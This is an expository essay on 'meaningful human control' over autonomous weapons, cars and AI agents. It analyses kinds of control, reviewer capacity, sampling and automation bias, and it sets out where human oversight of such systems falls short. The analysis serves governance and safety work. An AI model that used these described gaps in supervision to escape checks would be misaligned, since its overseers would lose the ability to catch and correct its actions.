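# Human control as a principle for governing autonomous technology

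## What human control is asked to do

The principle of human control holds that people should direct what autonomous technology does and answer for the results. Lawmakers, diplomats and companies appeal to it. Most of the literature comes from the debate on weapons, but the problem of keeping control arises wherever a person is in charge of a machine that acts on its own.

Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, the US Patriot air-defence system wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the pilots. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) cites this as a real example of a malfunctioning weapon, rather than its operator, choosing the target. In 2016, a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck ahead for part of the sky, and the driver died in the crash (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*). Having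 a person at the wheel did not prevent it. An engineer might also ask an AI agent, a program that plans its own steps and operates other software, to rebuild a company's billing system, and leave it running for days. She could stop it at any moment, yet have read almost nothing of what it had done.

The air-defence crew, the driver and the engineer all have some control. It is much harder to say whether they have enough, and for what purpose.

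### Autonomous systems and the limits they exceed

An *autonomous system* is a machine that, once started, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

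The definition depends on what the weapon does. It excludes a remotely piloted drone, however advanced, because the pilot decides on each strike. A fairly simple munition with no AI can meet the definition if it picks its targets by what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "sensor processing rather than human input".

Sensor-fused weapons, which several armies already had a decade ago, are under human control in some respects and not in others. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo from a British group that works on weapons policy, describes how they are used. A commander picks an area and launches the weapon over it. The weapon's sensors search for anything that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon homes in on the first match. The commander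 chooses the place, the time and the kind of target, but not the specific object the weapon hits. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also fit the profile.

Some people think controlling an autonomous system is a contradiction. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) quotes a critic who holds that calling a machine autonomous means it operates outside human control. She also notes that campaigners for a ban have begun to define autonomous weapons as those that lack meaningful control. Their definition assumes an answer that should come from examining the system, whereas defining autonomy by function leaves open whether people control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control.

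Human control is difficult because autonomous systems can exceed the people who supervise them in speed, the number of actions they take at once, complexity and skill.

Speed is the most familiar obstacle to human control. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries have defensive systems for missile, rocket or aircraft attacks that may leave a person too little time to respond. The crew sets the rules of engagement, switches the system on and monitors it, but does not trigger each shot. Crootof argues that requiring a person to approve every action in cyber defence would be a dangerous impediment. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, imagines a drone operator who has fifteen seconds to approve a strike on a vehicle before it reaches a residential area. In her scenario, the operator is still deliberating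 with three seconds left, the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

The number of simultaneous decisions is a separate limit, since a person who could handle any one decision may still fail at fifty at once. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, write that air and missile defences have automatic modes because several simultaneous threats could otherwise overwhelm a ship or a base. An operator who supervises a swarm of drones faces the same limit, but because of the number of drones rather than the number of threats.

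Complexity is about how well a person can foresee the system's effects. Article 36 (2016) argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation make outcomes less predictable and so reduce control. People and vehicles move in and out of the area, and the commander's intentions may change after launch. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that a person can predict an action correctly and still misjudge its results, because the results also depend on the environment. Similarly, the engineer may know exactly what kind of edit her agent makes to a file but have little idea how a week of such edits will affect the billing.

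If a machine does a task better than its supervisor, the result may get worse each time the supervisor overrules it. Trabucco observes that part of the case for autonomous targeting is that human decisions at that stage are slower and prone to error. Crootof argues that in many cases a precision-guided munition endangers fewer soldiers and civilians than a bomber with a human pilot. She would therefore reject any definition of control that increased control but put either group in more danger. Her argument depends on the machine being better in the situation at hand, which someone has to establish first.

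### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The term "human control" was in use before anyone added an adjective to it. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier his own ministry had published a doctrine note describing a drone that finds targets and reports them to a human supervisor. The note said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed what the laws of war require.

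Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, set the pledge beside the doctrine. Its central observation is that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters at all. If setting parameters counts as human control, then every weapon is under human control and the minister had promised nothing. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and gave three requirements:

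- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason why a given object came up as a target, the aim of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
- **Action:** a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** those who weigh the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

In its memo of November 2013, Article 36 imagined a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. Horowitz and Scharre use the same example, placing the person in a room with a light bulb. A human fires the weapon each time, yet nobody would say that this person has meaningful control over it. They compare this with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer guides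 the missile after launch. They argue that the pilot does have control, because he combines the sensor data with what he knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether this engagement is lawful. The person in the room relies on about as much machinery as the pilot but has no information on which to base such a judgment.

By 2016 the group had reduced the idea to two premises, which also appear in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats by Roff and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who presses a button when a computer prompts them to, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Some human control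 is therefore necessary, and it must pass a threshold. The word "meaningful" refers to that threshold but does not specify where it lies. Article 36 conceded that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have been just as vague. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word is general and partly because it suggests something human rather than administrative.

This openness explains why states that could not agree on a ban could nearly all accept the phrase. Crootof sets out three readings: an informed human approves each possible action of the weapon, a human watches and can veto, or the original programming is control enough. Campaigners favour the first because it would allow only semi-autonomous weapons. A US delegate in 2014 reportedly implied something close to the third, that people would of course control such weapons because they had programmed them. UNIDIR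 counted it as an advantage that the phrase gave governments a common language whatever their technical knowledge.

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was at least partly deliberate. In CERL's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), an essay for a university centre on ethics and the rule of law, Roff recalled that Moyes had privately called the phrase a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table. Several states told the UN meetings that it was too vague and subjective to add anything, and the United States has kept to its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still urges states to preserve "meaningful human control" in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states have given themselves two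 more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it will bind them.

### What a concept must do in order to govern

A phrase that everyone can accept is useful for starting a negotiation. To govern technology, it must also separate permitted cases from forbidden ones, specify what designers must build, and establish who is responsible for harm.

A definition of control can be too strict or too loose to distinguish between cases. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Almost no weapon in history would meet the committee's standard, so it cannot identify what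 is new about autonomous weapons. State Z's reading is too loose, since every machine has a programmer and nothing would be forbidden.

Horowitz and Scharre propose something in between. They would require that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they have enough information to ensure their actions are lawful, and that testing and training give them effective control over the weapon. Crootof expects states to keep arguing, now about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper training", but she doesn't regard this as fatal. The law already forbids weapons that are by nature indiscriminate, and that term is also vague. Campaigners said it covered anti-personnel landmines, and the United States answered that "smart" mines which destroy or deactivate themselves were different. The rule settled the extreme cases and left the middle to argument and practice. That may be enough for a treaty,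 but it is less help to an official considering a particular system that falls in the middle.

Designers need even more detail. Roff and Moyes found no common agreement on the form of human control that developers should work to build in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven traced the problem to the lack of a theory, without which neither lawmakers nor engineers can tell which rules or design guidelines follow from the principle. Even a plain instruction such as "show the operator how certain the system is" leaves designers with choices that can affect the operator's decision. Trabucco points out that a display showing a 95 percent probability of an enemy target may draw a different response from one that stresses the 5 percent chance of error, although both give the same information.

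Holding someone responsible fairly is much harder than naming a person to blame. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blame without these conditions may be unjust and hard to enforce in court. Crootof calls the untrained person who presses the button a rubber stamp and probably a scapegoat. Trabucco objects that accountability should not count as part of control, because it comes after the attack and has no effect on how the system performs. She has a point about the machine, but the arrangement also includes people, and Roff and Moyes argue that people take more care beforehand when they expect to face consequences.

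A rule can meet one of these demands and miss another. Suppose a ministry requires an officer to use a screen to approve every strike. Designers then know what to build and investigators know whom to question, but an officer who automatically approves every request still complies.

### Judging a claim of control

An assessor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that people control a system. The control is *substantive* if it changes what the system does, for the controller's reasons. It is *nominal* if it exists only on paper, as when someone approves a decision they cannot assess. The claim is an *enabling fiction* if those who rely on it know it is not strictly true, but it makes a worthwhile practice possible, as some legal fictions do.

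The tests that lead to a verdict have a natural order, because each depends on answers to the ones before it:

1. Establish which kind of control the claim asserts. Roff insists that she and Moyes meant processes and rules that people create, never physical control of the weapon, and evidence about a stop button neither supports nor refutes a claim of that sort.
2. Check whether people can keep up with the system, given its speed, the number of things it does at once and its complexity.
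3. Check whether the system responds to human reasons, a condition that philosophers call *tracking*. A supervisor with plenty of time achieves little if the system would act the same way whatever she wanted.
4. Check whether someone can answer for the outcome, which takes at least one person who understood both the system and their own responsibility for it.
5. Ask whether the earlier answers still hold when the system is more capable than its supervisors, who may then be unable to tell good work from bad.
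6. Decide whether the control is substantive or nominal and, if people do not strictly have the control claimed, whether the claim does enough good to keep as a fiction.

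## Establish which kind of control is claimed

Phalanx and Goalkeeper are rapid-fire naval guns that defend against missiles automatically, without the crew triggering each shot. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that engineers developed them in the 1970s without any AI. The crew sets minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach, and the gun fires at anything within those limits, including friendly targets. The crew can physically disable the gun.

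Whether people control this gun depends on what "control" refers to. People control its settings and off switch, but no person chooses the target. Two people can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the gun is under human control. Official definitions of autonomy differ too. Under the US definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator can override it, whereas NATO defines autonomy as functioning "without outside intervention".

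Many disputes about human control are of this kind. An assessor can get past them by asking who has control, what they control, when they exercise it and by what means.

### What each word can mean

Wood (2026) notes in a defence of unsupervised systems that each word in "meaningful human control" can be interpreted separately. These interpretations lead to quite different requirements.

"Meaningful" usually describes the control, and rules out control as minimal as that of the person with the fire button. It can also describe the human. A hospital that puts a receptionist in charge of software for reading X-rays has a human in control, but only someone trained to read the images could spot a mistake. Or it can describe what people control. Someone who objects to software that ranks job applicants may think that people should decide what makes a good applicant, however well the operator understands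 the software.

"Human" could refer to the designer, the operator, a government or the person whom the system affects. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival ideas of controlling technology, illustrates the difference with two stories. In Goethe's poem, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to do his work and cannot make it stop, which the essay describes as a designer's view of the problem. The second story is about Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop that she barely understands and can't afford to protect. Someone eventually uses its camera and microphone to record her secretly. Jessica lacked control from the start, although no machine had escaped its designer. The computer security field had developed by serving armies and large organisations.

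"Human control" can also mean humanlike control, as when chess commentators call a move "human". In this sense, a machine could exercise human control without any person taking part, if it responded to the considerations that would motivate a person. The tracking condition comes close to this reading.

The word "control" doesn't specify what people control. It could be a single act, a whole system, the goal the system serves or the operation it belongs to. With machine learning, it could also be the data used to train the system. A doctor who knows that a skin-cancer program was trained almost entirely on images of pale skin can give its result less weight when her patient has dark skin. She then controls what happens because of the result, even though she has no control over how the program reaches it.

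### Four kinds of control

The time and the means of control separate four kinds, which often occur together.

*Operational control* is the power to start a system and to steer or stop it while it runs. A driver with her hands on the wheel has it, and so does an engineer who can halt her AI agent with a keystroke. It is the easiest kind to verify because an inspector can press the stop button and see whether the machine stops. But people can have this power without knowing when to use it. For example, the engineer who had read almost nothing of her agent's work on the billing system still had full operational control.

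Under *supervisory control*, the system carries out individual actions while a person watches and intervenes when something goes wrong. Military writers describe this person as "on the loop". A person "in the loop" takes a direct part in each decision, and a system is "off the loop" if nobody can guide or override it once it is deployed. Supervisory control works only if the supervisor notices the problem in time and knows what to do about it.

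*Control by limits set in advance* means that a person decides where, when, for how long and on what the system may act, and need not attend to it while it runs. The naval crew's speed and angle settings are such limits. Schraagen points out that people also set limits for loitering munitions, which circle over an area looking for a class of target such as enemy radars, by programming the parameters that a target must meet. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an article on delegating work to AI agents, recommends access restrictions and spending limits, among other controls. If the engineer let her agent work on a copy of the billing database, she would know that no customer would get a wrong bill tonight, without having to foresee any of the agent's edits.

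In *control by institutions and procedures*, an organisation decides who may use the system, for what purpose and with whose approval, and reviews the results. Persuasion's *Delegation and Destruction* compares AI agents with human subordinates, whom organisations control through rules set beforehand, reviews afterwards and the power to appoint and remove them. The engineer's company might require a colleague to approve the new billing code before it goes live, though the colleague never operates the agent and may not know when it is running.

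Strength in one kind of control can make up for weakness in another. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* observes that an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one. The engineer therefore can't supervise each edit, but she can restrict what the agent edits. These restrictions don't prevent mistakes in the work the agent is allowed to do. An agent that works only on a copy can still write a billing rule that charges people twice, and the company would need a review or a test to catch it.

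### Control spread through an organisation

Roff's processes and rules are this institutional kind of control. In her CERL essay, she places them on three levels: before, during and after a war. They include the chain of command that authorises a weapon's use. No weapon stays under anyone's physical control after release, so she finds it perverse to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because a person fires the mortar.

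This may seem to conflict with Article 36's demands for control over individual attacks and for a positive act by an operator. Roff answers that the law applies its tests, such as whether a target is military, at the level of the attack. Control at that level means limiting the system in time and space so that people can anticipate its effects. Her reading explains the demand for control over individual attacks better than the demand for a positive act.

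She also borrows a distinction from US military doctrine. *Positive control* ensures that authorised instructions are carried out, and *negative control* prevents unauthorised use. A lock that needs two officers' keys gives negative control, but it doesn't ensure that the weapon does what the officers ordered. A ministry that says its weapons are "under control" could mean either kind.

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that any analysis should begin with how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. On an ICRC blog, she describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, in cloud and heavy rain. The bombs steer themselves to a set of coordinates by GPS. The example was part of a research project that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

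Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, a recommended type and number of weapons, an aim point and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within bombing range of the compound and typically does not see it. The aircraft's computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs guide themselves to the aim point. The pilot never gathers intelligence or assesses whether the strike is lawful.

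This pilot is much like the person who presses a button when a light comes on, except that a briefing has told the pilot what the target is and what the bombs should do to it. Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether the briefing makes the release an informed decision, and concludes that this may be the wrong question. She would ask how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over the critical decisions. Control is distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm, choose weapons and impose restrictions. Some of them act before anyone has considered which weapon to use.

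The F-16 case involves no autonomous weapon. If meaningful control requires the person who releases the weapon to judge the attack, some ordinary bombing already lacks it, and critics can't say that autonomy would take it away. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, is more permissive. He argues that in many situations a state may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if it follows steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use them.

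But distributed control can have gaps that don't show up in a list of the people involved. Suppose a family takes shelter in the compound after the lawyers have approved the strike. Everyone has done their job properly with the information they had, and the pilot, the last person able to withhold the bombs, can't see the family. An assessor who is told that control is spread across an organisation should ask who could discover that an earlier step has gone wrong or is out of date, and whether that person could still stop the attack. Ekelhof's example is also limited to a planned attack on a building. When targets appear at short notice, the pilot's part in legal compliance may be very different, and the briefing may be so short that the pilot doesn't know the type of target.

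### Control with no one watching

Wood makes the strongest claim for limits set in advance. He argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide, watch or recall after launch. If control required someone to oversee each attack as it happens, he writes, the requirement would amount to a ban. It would also rule out missile defences that almost nobody objects to.

Wood's simplest example is a thermostat. He sets it to 72°F, and it then turns the heating and cooling on and off without him. He still controls the temperature of his office, because the device carries out what he decided. Wood calls such a device *will-extending*. In a second version, the thermostat senses how warm he feels and uses machine learning to get better at this. One day he wears a thick sweater, and the thermostat cools the room just as a colleague with a medical condition arrives. Wood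 says that he still had control of the thermostat and simply forgot about his colleague.

For weapons, Wood describes how people can narrow down what might happen. An anti-tank weapon might identify targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out in their vehicles. They can also make it switch itself off after an hour, or require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction between the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies its rules, and the *policy loop*, in which people write them. He thinks control depends on the policy loop.

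On this view, a person can approve every decision and still lack control. Wood contrasts will-extending systems with *will-offloading* ones, to which people hand over their judgment. His main example is software that recommends targets to an officer. The officer makes every final decision but may come to defer to the software, and Wood thinks an officer who does so controls nothing. The person who planned an attack by an unsupervised weapon may therefore have more control than the person who approves each strike. Wood grants that design and training affect how far officers defer. He also assumes throughout that the users are competent and acting in good faith.

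The comparison with simpler devices is weakest for systems that keep learning after release. Wood acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says that the human control he relies on "rules out" such systems, and in his conclusion he lists them among those that people probably ought not to deploy. But his smart thermostat seems to be one of them, if it keeps learning while he works. It still seems harmless, and limits on the heating can explain why. Suppose that the heating can't take the room below 60°F or above 80°F. Learning changes the temperature that the thermostat picks within that range, but not the range itself. In the anti-tank weapon, however, the description of a tank is one of the limits. If the weapon revises that description in the field, its users still control where and for how long it searches, but no longer what it searches for.

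So a learning system can be under control in Wood's sense as long as its learning can't alter the limits that matter, but people may still not foresee what it does within those limits. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts an argument by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals). If a game has known legal moves and a clear way to score them, a program that adjusts its play to score higher can learn to beat its designer while staying within every limit the designer set.

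Unforeseen conditions cause a different problem, because they can make a limit useless without any change in the machine. The anti-tank weapon is safe at night only if there are no bulldozers in the area. If there is a 2 percent chance that one drives in during any given hour, independent of other hours, the chance rises to about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) over a ten-hour search and about 38 percent over a full day. A grenade, to which Wood compares such weapons, explodes within seconds, so the thrower's knowledge of the area has little time to go out of date.

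Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the gap between release and impact grows, but he denies that the gap removes control. In his view, people control the actions they set in motion but never fully control outcomes. If a weapon is too unpredictable to spare civilians, he says, using it may break the legal duty to distinguish them from soldiers, but its users still control it. He even says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun, though he uses it with gross negligence. This is hard to reconcile with Wood's own requirement that users be able to reasonably foresee a system's effects. Control in this sense is also a weak assurance, since a system could be under control and still be reckless to use. An official who hears a manufacturer claim that a system is under control should ask what evidence supports each limit and how long that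 evidence remains valid.

### The control paradox

New technologies are often meant to improve our control over a task, yet software, AI and robots cause understandable fears that machines will take control away. Di Nucci (2020) names this pattern in *The Control Paradox*. He finds something similar in politics, where voters delegate power to representatives to govern themselves better and then feel disempowered. He thinks a better understanding of delegation could help.

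The paradox goes away if we separate control over results from control over the process. GPS guidance lets the F-16 pilot's commanders hit a chosen building through cloud and rain, which gives them more control over the result. It also means the pilot no longer finds the target or aims at it, and so has less control over the process. People who celebrate the accuracy and people who worry about the pilot's reduced role can both be right.

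Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, had already argued that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. They wrote that the difficult task is to work out the limits of sustainable delegation. One limit follows from the distinction between results and process. Delegation gives people more control over results only if they can say what result they want and tell whether they got it. A commander can compare a bomb crater with a set of coordinates, but an engineer who asks for a "better" billing system may have no such check, especially as AI agents can produce convincing work that is subtly wrong. Without a check, she would give up control of the process without gaining control of the result.

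Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, study how public authorities delegate tasks to AI, using principal-agent theory, which analyses what happens when one party acts on behalf of another. They ask whether people can understand and challenge the AI's decisions, and whether the delegation can be reversed. A welfare office might use software that decides claims more consistently than its staff did. If the office has since dismissed the staff who knew how to assess claims, it can't easily take the task back. It controls the results for now, but it has lost control over whether to go on delegating.

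### One car, several answers

These senses of control conflict when a person and a car share the driving. In a hypothetical case, a car can steer, accelerate and brake by itself on main roads, but its driver must watch and take over when necessary. A commuter enters her office address, picks a top speed and a following distance, and switches the automation on. The manufacturer changed the braking software overnight. She is reading a message when a pedestrian steps into the road, and the car brakes too late.

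Did a human control the car at that moment?

| Sense of control | Held by | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Driver | Yes | The brake pedal would have overridden the automation |
| Supervisory | Driver | No | She was not watching the road |
| Limits set in advance | Driver | Partly | She chose the speed and distance, but did not know about the new software |
| Limits set in advance | Manufacturer | Yes | Its engineers decided where the automation works and when it brakes |
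| Institutions and procedures | Regulator | Over the fleet, but not this trip | It can order a recall after the accident |
| Control over the goal | Driver | Yes | The car was taking her to the office |
| Control by the person affected | Pedestrian | No | She could not catch the driver's eye before crossing |

The manufacturer can truthfully say that the driver was able to take over at any time, and an investigator can truthfully say that nobody was supervising the car. If the automation usually brakes better than the driver does, handing over may also have given her more control over whether she reaches the office without hitting anyone, although she had less control over this particular stop. Assessing the manufacturer's claim requires knowing which row of the table it belongs to and whether that row is the one that matters for the decision. A regulator deciding whether drivers can serve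 as a safeguard needs to know whether they have the kind of control in the second row, which evidence about the brake pedal can't show.

Improving one kind of control may weaken another. Suryana (2026) maintains in the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* that the only way to keep people feeling responsible during automated driving is for them to continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This is a strong claim, and feeling responsible is not the same as being able to take over. But if the claim is even roughly right, a smoother and more reassuring ride will make the driver a worse supervisor without changing her operational control.

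The answers change again if the car has no driver. Delft Design for Values (2018) distinguishes cars that people can drive manually or in automated mode from fully computer-controlled "pods" that a supervisor, who may be elsewhere, watches continuously. The commuter in a pod would still choose the destination but would have no brake pedal and no duty to watch the road. Operational and supervisory control would pass to the supervisor, and an assessor would have to find out how many other pods that person was watching at the time.

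## Check whether people can keep up with the system

The supervisor of a single driverless pod can follow most of what it does. If the company gives her thirty pods, her brake command works as well as before, but she may not notice in time which pod needs it. An assessor can use simple arithmetic to find out a good deal about whether she can keep up, before studying how real operators behave.

### Time for each decision

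Suppose a welfare office's software recommends decisions on 20 claims an hour, and a caseworker needs four minutes to check each one. She can check 15 an hour, so the backlog grows by 5 an hour and reaches 40 by the end of an eight-hour day. If her manager insists that she check all 20 each hour, she has three minutes for each, and the office would have to show that three minutes are enough.

A second caseworker would end the backlog. But people may wait a long time even without a permanent backlog, because work arrives unevenly. If claims arrive at random at an average of 14 an hour, one caseworker can keep up, but the average claim waits 28 minutes before she opens it. At 10 an hour, the average wait is 4 minutes. (For λ random arrivals an hour and a fixed checking time that allows μ checks an hour, queueing theory gives an average wait of λ/(2μ(μ − λ)) hours.) A reviewer who is busy 93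 percent of the time is a poor safeguard for anything urgent, even if she looks efficient on a staffing plan.

Extra staff can't shorten the time one judgement takes. If a decision is due in ten seconds and a careful check takes four minutes, no reviewer can finish in time, however many there are. So when an organisation claims that people review a system's decisions, an assessor should ask how many decisions each reviewer gets and how long they have after seeing a decision before it takes effect.

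### Checking a sample

People who can't check everything often check a sample. Suppose the engineer's billing agent makes 10,000 edits overnight, and each edit independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. In the morning she checks 500 of them at random. The chance that none of the 500 is harmful is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so she has only about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one harmful edit. She would have to check about 3,000 to raise that to 95 percent.

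Her chance of finding a harmful edit is 39 percent only if she recognises every one she reads. If she recognises 70 percent of them, it falls to about 30 percent. Even if she finds one, the night's work still contains about nine others.

A random sample is better for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, though 500 edits give only a rough estimate. If she finds no harmful edits, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 6 in 1,000, which is six times the true rate in this example.

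She can do much better if she knows where the harm is likely to be. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 edits change what a customer pays, and all the harmful ones are among them. Reading those 500 takes the same effort as reading the random sample, and she sees every harmful edit. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends dividing attention by risk, with the machine handling routine matters alone, people supervising decisions of moderate risk, and people making the high-risk decisions themselves. This suits the billing agent well but is much harder to apply to missile defence, where the decisions with the highest stakes also leave the least time.

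### Requisite variety

A supervisor may have enough time and see everything, yet still lack a suitable response. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) works out the minimum range of responses that a *regulator* needs. He used the term for anything that keeps an outcome within limits despite disturbances, such as a thermostat, an automatic pilot or a cyclist keeping her balance.

He described regulation as a game played on a table of letters. A player called D, for disturbance, picks a row. The regulator, R, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome.

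| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

With this table, R can always get an *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can also get *b* or *c* every time, and so has complete control of the outcome.

Now suppose there are more rows than columns, and that no outcome appears twice in the same column. With *c* columns, each outcome can then appear in at most *c* rows. If there are *r* rows, R can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. A regulator with 4 responses to 64 disturbances therefore leaves at least 64/4 = 16 different outcomes. Only variety in the regulator's responses can reduce the variety of the outcomes, which is Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 6 and the responses 2, so the outcomes have at least 4.

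The law is mathematical, and Ashby pointed out that no experiment or new invention could overturn it. But people can dispute whether a real job fits the table. R must know which disturbance has occurred before responding, and many supervisors don't. The figure of 16 is also only a minimum, and a badly arranged table may leave many more.

A stop button breaks the condition that no outcome appears twice in a column, because stopping the engineer's agent leads to the same outcome, a stopped agent, whatever has gone wrong. If she can accept that outcome, this one response handles all 64 faults. A ship's crew under missile attack can't accept it, because a stopped gun lets the missile through. Whether a system can stop safely matters more to a supervisor than the number of buttons on her screen.

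Ashby extended the law to tables in which outcomes repeat. If each outcome appears *k* times in every column, the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*). A supervisor can therefore lower the minimum by regulating coarser outcomes. Suppose the engineer ignores an invoice's layout and checks only whether the amount is right. If this merges outcomes so that each one appears four times in a column, the minimum drops from 16 to 64/(4 × 4) = 4.

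Something passive can also absorb disturbances before anyone has to respond, as a tortoise's shell does in one of Ashby's examples. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, calls this *buffering* and subtracts it from the variety the regulator must handle. The copy of the billing database is such a buffer.

The other option is to give the regulator more variety through tools or other people. Ashby's last chapter describes how a small regulator can select or build a larger one, which then does the regulating. The engineer can't compare 10,000 invoices by hand, but she can write a test that does. If the tool she uses is another AI, she needs a reason to trust that one too. Without such help, a person in charge of something very large has only one person's capacity. Ashby concluded from the law that even Hitler's own power to regulate Germany "amounted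 to just 1 man-power", but he added that this still had to be tested.

A person can have enough possible responses to control a system but too little information to choose between them. Ashby showed that a regulator can do no better than the channel that informs it. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. However skilled he is, he receives only 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. A supervisor who sees a one-line summary of each action has the same problem, because her response can't depend on anything the summary leaves out.

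### What supervising does to the supervisor

These calculations treat the supervisor's ability as constant. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at supervising. She wrote mainly about the control of industrial plants, with some examples from flying.

Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, she observed, and then leave people the parts they didn't know how to automate. Usually this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so operators who have spent years watching may be clumsy at the controls when they have to take over. They also lack the detailed sense of the plant's current state that they would have if they had been running it by hand. Machines tend to fail when something unusual is happening, which is when the job calls for more skill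 than normal.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more information, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

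The engineer with the AI agent has one advantage over Bainbridge's operators because she can usually pause the agent and take a day to read its work, whereas a chemical reaction continues. But a year of accepting the agent's edits could still leave her less able to judge them.

An alert, skilled supervisor may still trust the machine too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog, explains this bias by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. Deliberative reasoning is slow and draws heavily on memory. Automatic reasoning is quick and used for routine events. When people reason automatically, they pass over doubt, fit scraps of information into a familiar story and ignore gaps in the evidence. They tend to reason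 this way first when they deal with computers, so they overlook or never look for information that contradicts the computer's answer. This also happens to people whose whole job is to review a machine's decisions.

According to the essay, training and experience might overcome the bias, but this is doubtful for AI because operators may not understand the system well enough to notice when it fails. The essay gives no estimate of how strong the bias is, and its strength probably varies a great deal from one job to another. An organisation can measure it for its own staff by planting errors. If a caseworker approves 12 of 20 recommendations that her office has deliberately made wrong, she catches about 40 percent of errors.

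### The record in air defence

Air-defence crews have worked with automated advice and short deadlines for decades, and at least 89 armed forces now use automated air-defence systems. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 of them and examined four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that as machines took over more tasks, the operators' role shrank from active control to passive supervision. The tasks left to operators were "minimal but impossibly complex", much as Bainbridge had described in industrial plants.

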